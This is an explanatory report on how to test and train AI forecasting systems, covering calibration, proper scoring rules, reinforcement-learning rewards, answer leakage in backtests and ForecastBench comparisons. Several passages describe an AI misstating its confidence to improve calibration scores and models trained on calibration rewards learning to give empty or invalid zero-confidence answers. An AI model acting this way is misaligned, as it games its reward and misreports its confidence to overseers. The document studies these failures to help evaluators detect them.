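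One simple method, which Foster and Hart call forecast hedging, uses only the forecaster's own record. Suppose an ignorant Gantry can report 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. On the days it said 60%, two more bridges passed than forecast. On the days it said 70%, one fewer passed. Today it chooses between these forecasts at random, saying 60% with probability 1/3 and 70% with probability 2/3, so that the two errors balance. If today's bridge passes, the error grows if Gantry said 60% and shrinks if it said 70%. If the bridge fails, the reverse happens. On average the errors hardly grow, whatever the inspector does, so over many bridges they become negligible relative to the number of bridges.

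Foster and Vohra's proof treats forecasting as a game against nature. If nature had to announce its strategy first, the forecaster could calculate each day's true probability, round it to the nearest allowed figure and be almost perfectly calibrated. The minimax theorem, which covers games where one side's gain is the other's loss, then implies that the forecaster has a random strategy that does as well without the announcement.

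Other tests share calibration's weakness. The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that ends after a fixed number of results and that someone who knows the true probabilities would be very likely to pass. Keeping the test secret doesn't help in theory, since the forecaster can prepare for a mixture of possible tests. In practice, cheating may be hard. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only if it could efficiently factor large numbers.

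The overseer can't use a proper score to certify a single forecaster either, because the best achievable score depends on how unpredictable the bridges are, which the overseer doesn't know. But Foster and Vohra note that proper scores are a good way to compare two forecasters. The department can reasonably conclude that B's forecasts were better than the base rate, but not that they were the true probabilities.

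Calibration scores can also reward forecasters for hiding what they know. Suppose Gantry has ten bridges to forecast, with independent results, and its real credences are 90% for five of them and 50% for the rest. Success rates in groups of five vary a lot by chance, so if Gantry reports its real credences, it expects a reliability term (its calibration error) of 0.034. If it says 70% for all ten, it expects half that, 0.017, although its expected Brier score worsens from 0.17 to 0.21.

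With feedback, an AI can improve its calibration further by misstating its confidence. If eight of the nine bridges it put at 90% have passed, it can say 90% for a bridge it is certain will pass. Nine of the ten will then have passed, which matches the 90% forecast exactly.

### Gaining calibration without losing expertise

An expert that switched to the random method would have to ignore everything it knew. Foster and Hart's 2022 paper describes a way to keep the expertise, which they call "calibeating". The method replaces each figure the expert gives with the share of its earlier forecasts at that figure that came true. If the expert says 70%, but only 40% of the bridges it previously put at 70% have passed, the forecast becomes 40%.

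In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the whole reliability term. The guarantee holds for any sequence of forecasts and results, even one an adversary chose. The curve that the head of maintenance fitted to Gantry's figures has no such guarantee, but it needs far fewer results. The guarantee is only that the method will do about as well as the best fixed correction for each figure over the whole period, and no fixed correction will be good if the system was excellent last year and is useless now.

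The method also works with several forecasters. The overseer can keep a separate running average for each combination of forecasts, such as bridges that Gantry put at 90% and its rival put at 70%. In the long run, these averages will do at least as well as correcting either system alone, but many combinations will be rare, so their averages will settle slowly.

Foster and Hart (2026) examine whether these results depend on using the Brier score. A forecaster that becomes calibrated in the usual sense also becomes calibrated under every other proper scoring rule with bounded penalties, which excludes the logarithmic rule. But a forecaster can calibeat another on the Brier score and fail to do so on a different proper score, because which way of sorting the cases is more informative can depend on the rule.

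The Brier and logarithmic scores can disagree in the same way. Suppose half of 100 claims are true. One forecaster puts 80% on 50 of them, of which 40 are true, and 20% on the other 50, of which ten are true. A second forecaster is certain about 32 claims, and right about all of them, and puts 50% on the remaining 68, of which half are true. Both are perfectly calibrated. The first has the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.17, but the second has the better logarithmic score, 0.47 against 0.50. An overseer should choose which score to use before she sees the results, or she may choose the one that favors the system she likes.

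### Training models on their scores

Developers can also use a scoring rule as the reward when they train a model with reinforcement learning. The model answers a question several times, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. When developers train models to reason, they usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it doesn't discourage confidence in wrong answers.

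Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$c-(q-c)^2$$

Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right. The best confidence to state is *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

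The first term is essential. When the researchers rewarded calibration alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

The logarithmic penalty can have the same effect even with the first term. An answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has a reward of 0. An honest attempt has a higher expected reward only when its chance of being right is above about 65%. In a guessing game with five options, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, while the Brier version got 34% right. On a more realistic set of questions, the logarithmic version did not fall into this pattern, but it was slightly less accurate.

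In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs. With the usual reward, the model got 63.0% right and had a calibration error of 0.37. With the Brier penalty, it got 62.1% right and had an error of 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.46 with the usual reward and 0.21 with the Brier penalty, compared with 0.40 before training. The improvement carried over only partly, and an error of 0.21 is still large.

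One of the six shows how easily a calibration test can mislead. The model trained with the usual reward gave nearly every answer a confidence between 85% and 100%. It looked well calibrated on a set of common-sense questions because it happened to get about 90% of them right.

Other researchers have reported similar gains. After Guo and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence, most of its remaining errors were on answers it had said it was unsure about. *RL-ARC* (2026), a newer method that also uses the Brier score, draws on both the confidence a model expresses while reasoning and its confidence in the final answer.

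In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues compared five strictly proper scoring rules as rewards for forecasting. They trained copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, then tested them on 965 others. The first four rows below show the models trained with two familiar rules and two "beta" rules, which put extra weight on a chosen range of probabilities. A copy trained with the fifth rule, the spherical rule, scored 0.168.

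| Reward used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Beta, weighted toward low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta, weighted toward 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No further training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Events happened in 28.5% of the test questions, so forecasting 28.5% for every question would have given a Brier score of 0.204. Training with any of the rewards improved on the untrained model, and the choice between the Brier and logarithmic rewards made little difference to overall accuracy. A statistical model of the errors suggested that the Brier version had improved mostly by using more relevant information, and the logarithmic version partly by being less erratic. An overseer who will act on a single forecast may care more about reducing erratic errors.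 But each version in the main comparison was trained only once, and Turtel and colleagues found that small differences in accuracy could change between training runs.

A strictly proper reward doesn't guarantee calibrated forecasts, because the training method can distort the reward. In one common method, GRPO, the model makes several forecasts for each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores.

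Suppose a bridge has a 70% chance of passing, the reward is the logarithmic score, and the model tries three forecasts. Averaged over the two possible results, training pushes the model toward or away from each forecast by these amounts:

| Forecast | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 70% | +0.017 | +0.08 |
| 80% | −0.012 | +0.45 |

The division makes training favor a forecast of 80% instead of the correct one. The three scores are further apart when the bridge fails than when it passes, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it.

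In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found the same effect in practice when they trained a small model to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect cells. The model's calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, although accuracy was nearly the same. Damani's and Turtel's teams both left the division out.

Single outcomes are also noisy, since a good forecast of 70% looks bad three times in ten. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small models on how events had turned out, and the models ended up forecasting 50% for every question. Training on prediction market prices worked better. In a note from October 2026, Levy regrets keeping the division and says this weakens the results of training on outcomes.

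Training of this kind can improve a model's credences, but it doesn't make the model's endorsement of them informative. The reward depends on the confidence the model states for each question and on what happens, not on whether it calls its figures trustworthy in general, so a well-trained model has no more reason to call them trustworthy than a badly trained one. A developer could reward a model for correctly predicting its own pass rate on each kind of bridge, but those predictions would be forecasts too, and the overseer would have to score them.

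### Prizes that encourage exaggeration

A proper score encourages honesty only if forecasters want the best expected score. Suppose the department asks ten suppliers to forecast five bridges and promises a contract to the one with the lowest Brier score. All ten believe that each bridge has an independent 90% chance of passing. If they are all honest, they tie, and each has a one in ten chance of the contract. If one supplier instead says 100% for every bridge, its expected score is worse, 0.10 instead of 0.09. But it has a 59% chance of winning outright, because it wins if all five bridges pass.

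According to *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024), the most popular way to run a forecasting contest is still to give the prize to the best total score, although researchers have known for years that this rewards dishonest reports. Witkowski et al. (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, warn that it encourages contestants to take big risks. This format also increases the role of luck, and *WOMAC* (2025) notes that weaker forecasters can easily win by chance. Earlier proposals for restoring the incentive to report honestly choose the winner partly at random, which adds more luck.

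The department could instead pay every supplier an amount that falls steadily as its Brier score rises. A supplier that wants to maximize its expected payment should then be honest, however well the others do. If the department can afford only one contract, it should at least test the suppliers on many more bridges. With 50 bridges, the supplier that always says 100% would beat nine honest rivals only if at most two bridges failed, which has a probability of about 11%.

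Suppliers may also try to choose which questions they answer, and average scores favor those who pick easy ones. According to the Alignment Forum's page on *Scoring Rules*, scoring forecasters against the crowd's average encourages them to answer only when they think they know more than the crowd. The simplest solution is to make every system forecast every bridge and score a missing forecast as if the system had given the base rate.

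## Building a test whose answers the system cannot know

A good score is evidence of forecasting skill only if the system didn't already have the answers. Researchers call it leakage when an answer reaches a system before it forecasts, through its training data, a search result or the wording of the question. If Gantry has read last year's inspection reports, an excellent Brier score on last year's bridges shows only that it can recall the results.

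### The procedure

The head of maintenance should start by listing the questions she will actually use Gantry for. If a third of her bridges are iron, about a third of the test bridges should be too, and she should pick them at random within each type. Test designers often take whatever questions are easy to find. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that half of the questions collected for one public benchmark came from a single database of armed conflicts. A high score on those questions would be weak evidence of how well a system answers questions about bridges.

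Next, she writes down which document will settle each question, by what date, and what happens if that document never appears. "Will the bridge pass?" also needs a rule for bridges that pass on condition of repairs. She should finish these rules before she sees any forecasts, so that she can't interpret a borderline result in Gantry's favor.

Gantry then makes its forecasts, before the inspections. Someone outside the project stores them with the date, the exact model version, the wording of the request and the tools Gantry could use. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a method for cases where nobody trusts anybody else to keep the record. The forecaster first publishes a code calculated from its forecasts and a secret number. Nobody can work out the forecasts from the code, but once the forecaster reveals the forecasts and the number, anyone can repeat the calculation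 and confirm that the forecasts haven't changed.

Someone other than Gantry or its supplier then settles the questions without seeing the forecasts. Finally, she scores every question she asked, treating a missing forecast as a forecast of the base rate. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) uses 50% for some kinds of missing forecast. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) logs invalid answers separately from wrong ones. This is useful because an invalid answer may only need a formatting fix, though both should count in the score.

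She can get the answers from three places:

| Source of answers | When she has results | How answers leak | Signs of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions kept private | At once | Someone publishes them, or the supplier trains on an earlier test | Scores drop on new questions of the same kind |
| Past events, with later information hidden | At once | Training data, web pages, the choice of questions | Accuracy jumps at the model's training cutoff, or drops when the search is cleaner |
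| Events still to come | After weeks or years | The outcome is settled before the forecast but not yet announced | Near-certain forecasts on questions that should be hard |

### Answered questions kept private

Suppose the department has 200 old inspection reports that it never published. It can test Gantry on them this afternoon if nothing in the files gives away the result. A photograph of fresh concrete would give it away, and so would a note about a road closure dated the day after the inspection. She should remove everything created after the date of the imagined forecast.

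Private questions may not stay private once the supplier has seen them. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which researchers deliberately put test questions into a model's training data. One copy of a question raised accuracy by about one percentage point, 16 copies by about 21 points, and 256 copies by about 40.

They also looked at programming problems with known publication dates. Relative to models with later cutoffs, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored about nine points higher on problems published just before their own training cutoffs than on problems published just after. The head of maintenance can run a similar check by comparing Gantry's scores on old and new reports. A second system should answer both sets too, in case the new bridges are harder to judge. It would be sensible to send Gantry only half of the 200 reports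 and save the rest for testing a later version.

### Past events hidden by a cutoff date

Forecasters can also practice on public events that have already happened. In a backtest, the tester picks a date in the past, asks the system what will happen next, and scores the answers immediately. The system must have no information from after that date, which is hard to ensure.

Developers usually state a cutoff date for a model's training data, but Paleka and colleagues warn that this date is guidance for users, not a guarantee. GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023, and its answers disclaimed knowledge of later events. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a mid-November meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. That answer may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. The safest boundary is the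 model's release date, as long as the developer doesn't change the model afterwards or add recent facts to its standing instructions.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work. According to *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), a model can avoid mentioning later events while its knowledge of them still improves its forecasts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes searching a model's written reasoning for facts it shouldn't have, but notes that finding none doesn't rule out leakage.

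Web search can also leak answers to the system. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 settled forecasting questions and asked Google only for pages from before each question opened. A third of the 38,879 pages contained later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page revealed something important, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo was worse, at 81% and 55%. A language model made these judgments and agreed with human graders on 76% of a sample of 134 pages.

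On 93 questions where a page had revealed the answer, a forecasting model had a Brier score of 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that gave away something important or the answer itself. It scored 0.244 with no pages, so practically all the benefit of searching came from leaks.

Some of the leaks would be hard to catch. A page about missile launches, first published in 2017, had updates through 2023. An old article had a sidebar of recent headlines. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024. The search engine's ranking can also leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous during the pandemic.

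Better filters help. Ma and colleagues limited the search by date, then had a second model read every result and remove any that contained information from after the cutoff. An audit still found leaks in 1.37% of the results that got through. A system could see up to 20 results per question. If the leaks were scattered at random, about 24% of the questions with 20 results would have at least one leak.

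*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replaces live search with a frozen collection of Reddit posts. The system can read only posts from before the chosen date, but the collection contains much less than the system would have in real use.

The choice of questions can give away answers even if the system has no outside information. If a backtest uses only settled questions and includes "Will this bridge close before 2040?", the answer must be yes, because a "no" couldn't be settled yet. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, had this sort of flaw. The remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer could have been settled by now.

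Questions written after the event can also give away their answers, because news reports are mostly about things that happened. One set asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Simple programs could get more than 80% of that set right by picking up on such patterns. An overseer can check her own questions the same way, by giving a simple program only their wording and seeing how many it gets right.

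### Detecting and measuring a leak

Even a partial leak can distort a score. Suppose that, without a leak, Gantry would have given a bridge a 60% chance of passing, and the bridge passed, for a Brier score of 0.16. If partial recall of a report moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the score drops by three-quarters to 0.04.

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check can indicate leakage where there is none. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorized the answers. Four still did significantly better on the older of these questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the Brier score relative to the crowd's forecasts. Models legitimately know more about the period close to their cutoff, which produces the same pattern as leakage.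 The check can also miss a real leak if the questions from before the cutoff are harder, because the leak can offset the difficulty and make the scores equal.

A sudden jump in scores at the cutoff is better evidence of memorization, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memorized answers stop there. Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but included the outcomes for only one copy. That copy's scores jumped by 0.052 at the cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the other. Among commercial models, they found one clear jump, of 0.078 for GPT-5.5, although only 60 of the questions came from before its cutoff. Four leading models compared with outside controls showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs, but the comparison could have missed leaks that changed scores by less than roughly 0.05 to 0.11.

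The most direct check is to compare a backtest with live forecasts. In *FinForesight*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for three models' forecasts about American companies, using matched one-week periods and scores with a maximum of 1. The average gap between backtest and live scores was 0.120 with ordinary search, 0.062 when they blocked pages with later dates, and 0.029 when a second model also filtered the contents. For one model's forecasts of how share prices would react to news, the gap fell from 0.231 to 0.008.

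A carefully filtered backtest can come close to live results, at least over one week and in one market, but Liu and colleagues still don't consider it a substitute for live testing. The head of maintenance could use a backtest to reject weak systems quickly, then run the slower live test only on the one she means to buy.

### Events still to come

The result of an inspection can't leak before the inspection happens, so the forecast has to come before the inspection, not just before the report. If the inspector visits on Monday and publishes on Friday, a forecast made on Wednesday could draw on a local news story about the visit. False information can also reach the system. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) mentions a live test that was vulnerable to fabricated web pages.

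A system can also do well in a live test by copying other forecasters. Many test questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much a system improves on the market price. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov do this by subtracting the system's Brier score from the market's, which gives exactly zero for a system that repeats the price. This matters to the head of maintenance because nobody runs a market on her bridges, so a system that did well by copying prices would have none to copy.

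### Questions that AI writes and settles

Writing hundreds of precise questions by hand is slow, but language models can now do most of it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) started with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. AI agents with web access read each one and drafted up to seven questions, with rules for settling them. Other agents checked whether each question was a real test of skill, was unambiguous, and could be settled automatically. Keeping only the questions with top marks on all three criteria, then removing duplicates, left 1,499 of the 14,073 drafts.

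Three copies of an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro later settled the questions, and one built on Claude Opus 4.5 helped with the 131 on which they disagreed. A human expert checked 100 questions chosen at random and found four errors. The system had given two questions the opposite of the correct answer, and two others had no valid answer and should have been annulled. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the system settles 4.9% of questions wrongly (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%) and that 3.9% should be annulled (1.1% to 8.4%), compared with about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions.

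The agents had trouble with databases that require filling in a search form, and with obscure events that no newspaper would report either way. They gave the wrong answer on whether the US had added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. An overseer who uses such agents should have a person check a random sample. The expert needed 13 minutes per question on average, so checking 100 takes about 22 hours, and checking all 1,499 would take about 325 hours.

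She should also avoid letting a model settle questions in a test it is taking. Gemini 3 Pro was both the main judge and the best forecaster on these questions, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. Reversing an answer changes the difference between two forecasters' squared errors by twice the gap between their forecasts. If 2% of the answers were reversed, the forecasts on those questions were 20 points apart, and every mistake favored Gemini, the mistakes would account for 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 of its 0.015 lead. Gemini would still be ahead in that worst case, but using a different judge removes the doubt.

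### A test with 3,000 market questions

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, September 2026) shows how easily a reasonable design can go wrong. Li, Li and Cong gave six models 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without web access. They called a question "post-cutoff" if it resolved on or after June 30, 2025. On those questions, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, better than the score of about 0.216 they would have got by forecasting the base rate every time.

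One date can't suit every model, however. Li and colleagues list a training cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In their breakdown, only 664 of its 1,152 scored "post-cutoff" questions resolved after that month, so the model could have seen the answers to the other 488. They also list its release as December 2025, before its cutoff, so at least one of these dates must be wrong.

There is no sign that Sonnet 4.6 benefited. It did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.5 on the same questions, though the difference could be due to chance. All four Claude models also scored worse on the older questions than on the newer ones, but that doesn't show the test was clean, for the reasons Zhang and Stadie give. Scoring the 664 questions separately would have been more informative.

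Sonnet 4.6's score of 0.189 also excludes 350 unreadable answers to the newer questions. If each had received the base rate's score, its total would have been about 0.195, and it would have ranked last among the Claude models instead of third.

Li and colleagues didn't compare the models with Polymarket's own prices, so it's hard to know whether 0.19 is good. The mix of subjects also affects the score. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports, a much larger difference than any between the Claude models' overall scores. Part of the difference between subjects may be because some have more lopsided base rates.

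### How many results are enough

Suppose the head of maintenance wants to know whether 90% of Gantry's claims come true or only 80%. She is willing to take a 5% risk of rejecting a system that is right 90% of the time, and wants an 80% chance of catching one that is right 80% of the time. The standard approximation gives

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9\times 0.1}+0.842\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2}}{0.9-0.8}\right)^2\approx 69$$

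where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In practice, she would reject Gantry if 12 or more of 69 claims turned out false. Because she can only count whole failures, the exact chances are 4% and 75%.

This test assumes Gantry is right until the evidence shows otherwise. If she would rather start by assuming 80%, she needs 83 claims. Smaller differences require far more claims, about 250 to tell 90% from 85%.

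Rare failures take the longest to test for. If a system fails with probability *f* on each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For *f* = 1%, this first falls below 5% at 299 trials, which would take six years at 50 inspections a year. A single year without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 6%. If one failure occurs, she needs 473 trials in total to rule out a rate of 1%.

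Mistakes in settling the questions can ruin this kind of test. If the judge reverses 2% of the answers, even a perfect system will appear to fail about six times in 299 trials. A person should therefore check every apparent failure and a sample of the successes.

To find out whether a system beats a market, she needs to know how much luck affects the comparison. Let *b* be the market's probability, *p* the system's, and *o* the outcome, coded 0 or 1. The system's advantage on one question is

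$$(b-o)^2-(p-o)^2=b^2-p^2-2o(b-p)$$

Only the last term depends on the outcome. If the event's true probability is *q*, the variance is therefore 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)². Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use this to calculate how many questions it takes to detect an average advantage of *α*, with the same 5% and 80% as before:

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\alpha}\right)^2\times 4q(1-q)(b-p)^2$$

They assume that *q* is 50% and that the system and the market typically differ by 15 points. Detecting an advantage of 0.02 then takes about 350 questions, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 1,390. In their simulation with 350 questions, three imaginary systems beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, which was too little to rule out luck.

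| What she wants to establish | Independent results needed |
|---|---|
| 90% of claims come true, not 80% | 69 |
| 90% of claims come true, not 85% | about 250 |
| The failure rate is below 1% | 299, with no failures |
| The failure rate is below 0.1% | about 3,000, with no failures |
| The system beats the market by 0.02 | about 350 |
| The system beats the market by 0.01 | about 1,390 |

All these numbers assume that the results are independent. Bridges on the same river may all suffer from the same flood, and ten questions about one election are partly the same question. If *N* questions come in groups of *m*, and the results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth only

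$$N_{\text{effective}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 500 questions in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, that is 500/3.7, or about 135. To get the equivalent of 69 independent claims from such groups, she would need about 255.

Adding questions to the same groups soon stops helping, so she would do better to add more rivers. If the 500 questions came from only ten rivers, they would be worth about 32 independent questions, and even an unlimited number of bridges on those rivers would be worth no more than 33.

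### Selection, and records that no longer apply

A supplier can follow the whole procedure and still mislead her by choosing which results to report. Suppose it tests 20 versions of a system on 350 questions each, and none is better than the market. Under the assumptions above, each version's measured advantage has a standard error of 0.008. If the versions' luck is independent, the best of the 20 will appear to beat the market by about 0.015 on average. Publishing forecasts in code doesn't prevent this, because a supplier could enter 20 versions under different names and advertise the winner.

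She should ask how many versions the supplier tried, then test the chosen one on new questions and count only those results. She should also set the number of questions in advance, so that the supplier can't stop when a lucky streak has raised the score.

When a test's questions are correlated, the top-scoring system is more likely to have been lucky. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in September 2024 with questions about American politics in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the presidential election. A system that treats one candidate's victory as certain has roughly an even chance of scoring very well. A system that allows for both results will probably score lower than one that was certain of the actual winner. Repeating the test from several starting dates helps, because each major event then dominates the results for only one date.

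Even an honest record may be for a system she can no longer buy. Suppliers withdraw old models, and the replacement may be worse at forecasting. In Li and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on the 1,501 newer questions both answered, a small but statistically significant difference. Changing a model's tools can matter more. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.87 on valuing shares with one set of research software and 0.62 with another.

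The record therefore applies only to the combination of model, instructions and tools that produced it. The head of maintenance should ask the supplier for notice of any change and for a period when both versions are available, so that she can have both make forecasts for the same bridges before each inspection. If the supplier replaces Gantry without warning, the old record is only a reason to try the new version.

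## What the public records of AI forecasters show

A department that can't wait for hundreds of its own results can start with results others have collected. Two especially well-documented public records are ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, and FutureEval, a series of tournaments on Metaculus. Both suggest that the best AI systems now forecast short-range events about as well as the best people. How relevant this is to the head of maintenance depends on which questions the systems answered and what information they had.

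### How ForecastBench scores a forecast

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from databases of things like share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket. One market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

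Forecasters answer different sets of questions, so raw Brier scores would favor anyone who got an easy set. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains how the scorers adjust for difficulty. On a market question, they subtract the market's squared error from the forecaster's. If the market put 80% on an event that didn't happen, its squared error is 0.64. A forecaster who said 70% has a squared error of 0.49, so the adjusted score is −0.15. Lower is better, and zero means the forecaster did as well as the market. Dataset questions have no market, so a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together.

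The leaderboard then converts the scores to a scale called the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

$$\text{Brier Index} = \left(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)\times 100$$

Here higher is better. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always says 50% gets 50.

The human scores come from about 40 superforecasters who made their forecasts once, in July 2024. Current AI systems haven't answered any of those questions, so the comparison depends entirely on the adjustment for question difficulty.

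In July 2026 the institute found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. Two xAI entries had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and Google DeepMind's had a p-value of 0.14. In January, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds had extrapolated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that parity would come in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

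Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters when only market questions were counted. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events.

The institute cautions that its extrapolation from 2024 gets less reliable over time, that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping confidence intervals are better evidence of parity than of an AI lead. The human data are also limited. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line*, a forum analysis, that the overall score weights dataset and market questions equally, although the superforecasters have 521 resolved dataset questions and only 57 resolved market questions.

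### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, responded within days with *Not So Fast*, which objects that the institute compared constantly improving AI systems with human forecasts that were two years old. The superforecasters had also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. An earlier Good Judgment post, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, argues that AI developers can now study the databases behind the dataset questions, while the superforecasters had to answer those questions without preparation.

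Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this dispute, but the institute agrees that the baseline is old. Given this objection, the July result shows only that the best systems have roughly matched what superforecasters did in 2024 under those conditions. They might still lose to a team whose members confer and update their forecasts.

The comparison may also be unfair to AI forecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the human score comes from a crowd's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than any one member's, while many AI entries use a single model. This matters less for Cassi, whose system combines forecasts from several models.

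The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Good Judgment expects that a round like the last one would update the comparison only temporarily.

Meanwhile, readers need to check the dates on the old human scores. In April 2026, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. By August, the superforecasters' index had dropped to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed. Their adjusted score was still −0.0173. Dominus found that the leaderboard adds the average difficulty of all its market questions back in before converting to the index, and this average had risen from about 0.056 to 0.077:

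$$\left(1-\sqrt{0.0561-0.0173}\right)\times100\approx 80.3 \qquad \left(1-\sqrt{0.0769-0.0173}\right)\times100\approx 75.6$$

Cassi's index in August was 76.6, one point ahead of superforecasters. Someone who compared it with the April figure for superforecasters would wrongly think Cassi was well behind.

### Scores that start from a market price

On market questions, forecasters in the main ForecastBench tournament see a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and they can get a decent score by repeating it. Good Judgment quotes the benchmark's managers as finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. An earlier Cassi system had a language model review any forecast that differed a lot from the market price, which improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01. The superforecasters also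 saw prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

Dominus worked out what a forecaster would score by submitting a price unchanged, which gives the other scores a reference point:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The institute's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same kind of models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price shown | 70.9 |
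| Anyone who submits the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median, from 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's leading system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the baseline models did little better than a program that always forecasts 50%. Giving them the price raised their scores by about 16 points, but they would have scored even higher by simply repeating it. The score of 68.1 therefore mostly measures the market's forecasting ability rather than the models'.

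If Gantry's supplier advertises a ForecastBench score, the head of maintenance should ask what the system scores without market prices, since no market covers her bridges. The baseline models also lacked the search tools that Gantry might have, so Gantry might do better than their 51.5.

Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market by repeatedly resampling the questions each had answered. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better. Without the correction, about 13 would look significantly better by luck even if all 527 were exactly as good as the market. Under the method Dominus used, a single entry would count as significantly better only if its p-value were below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001. Cassi's was 0.004 and the superforecasters' was 0.017.

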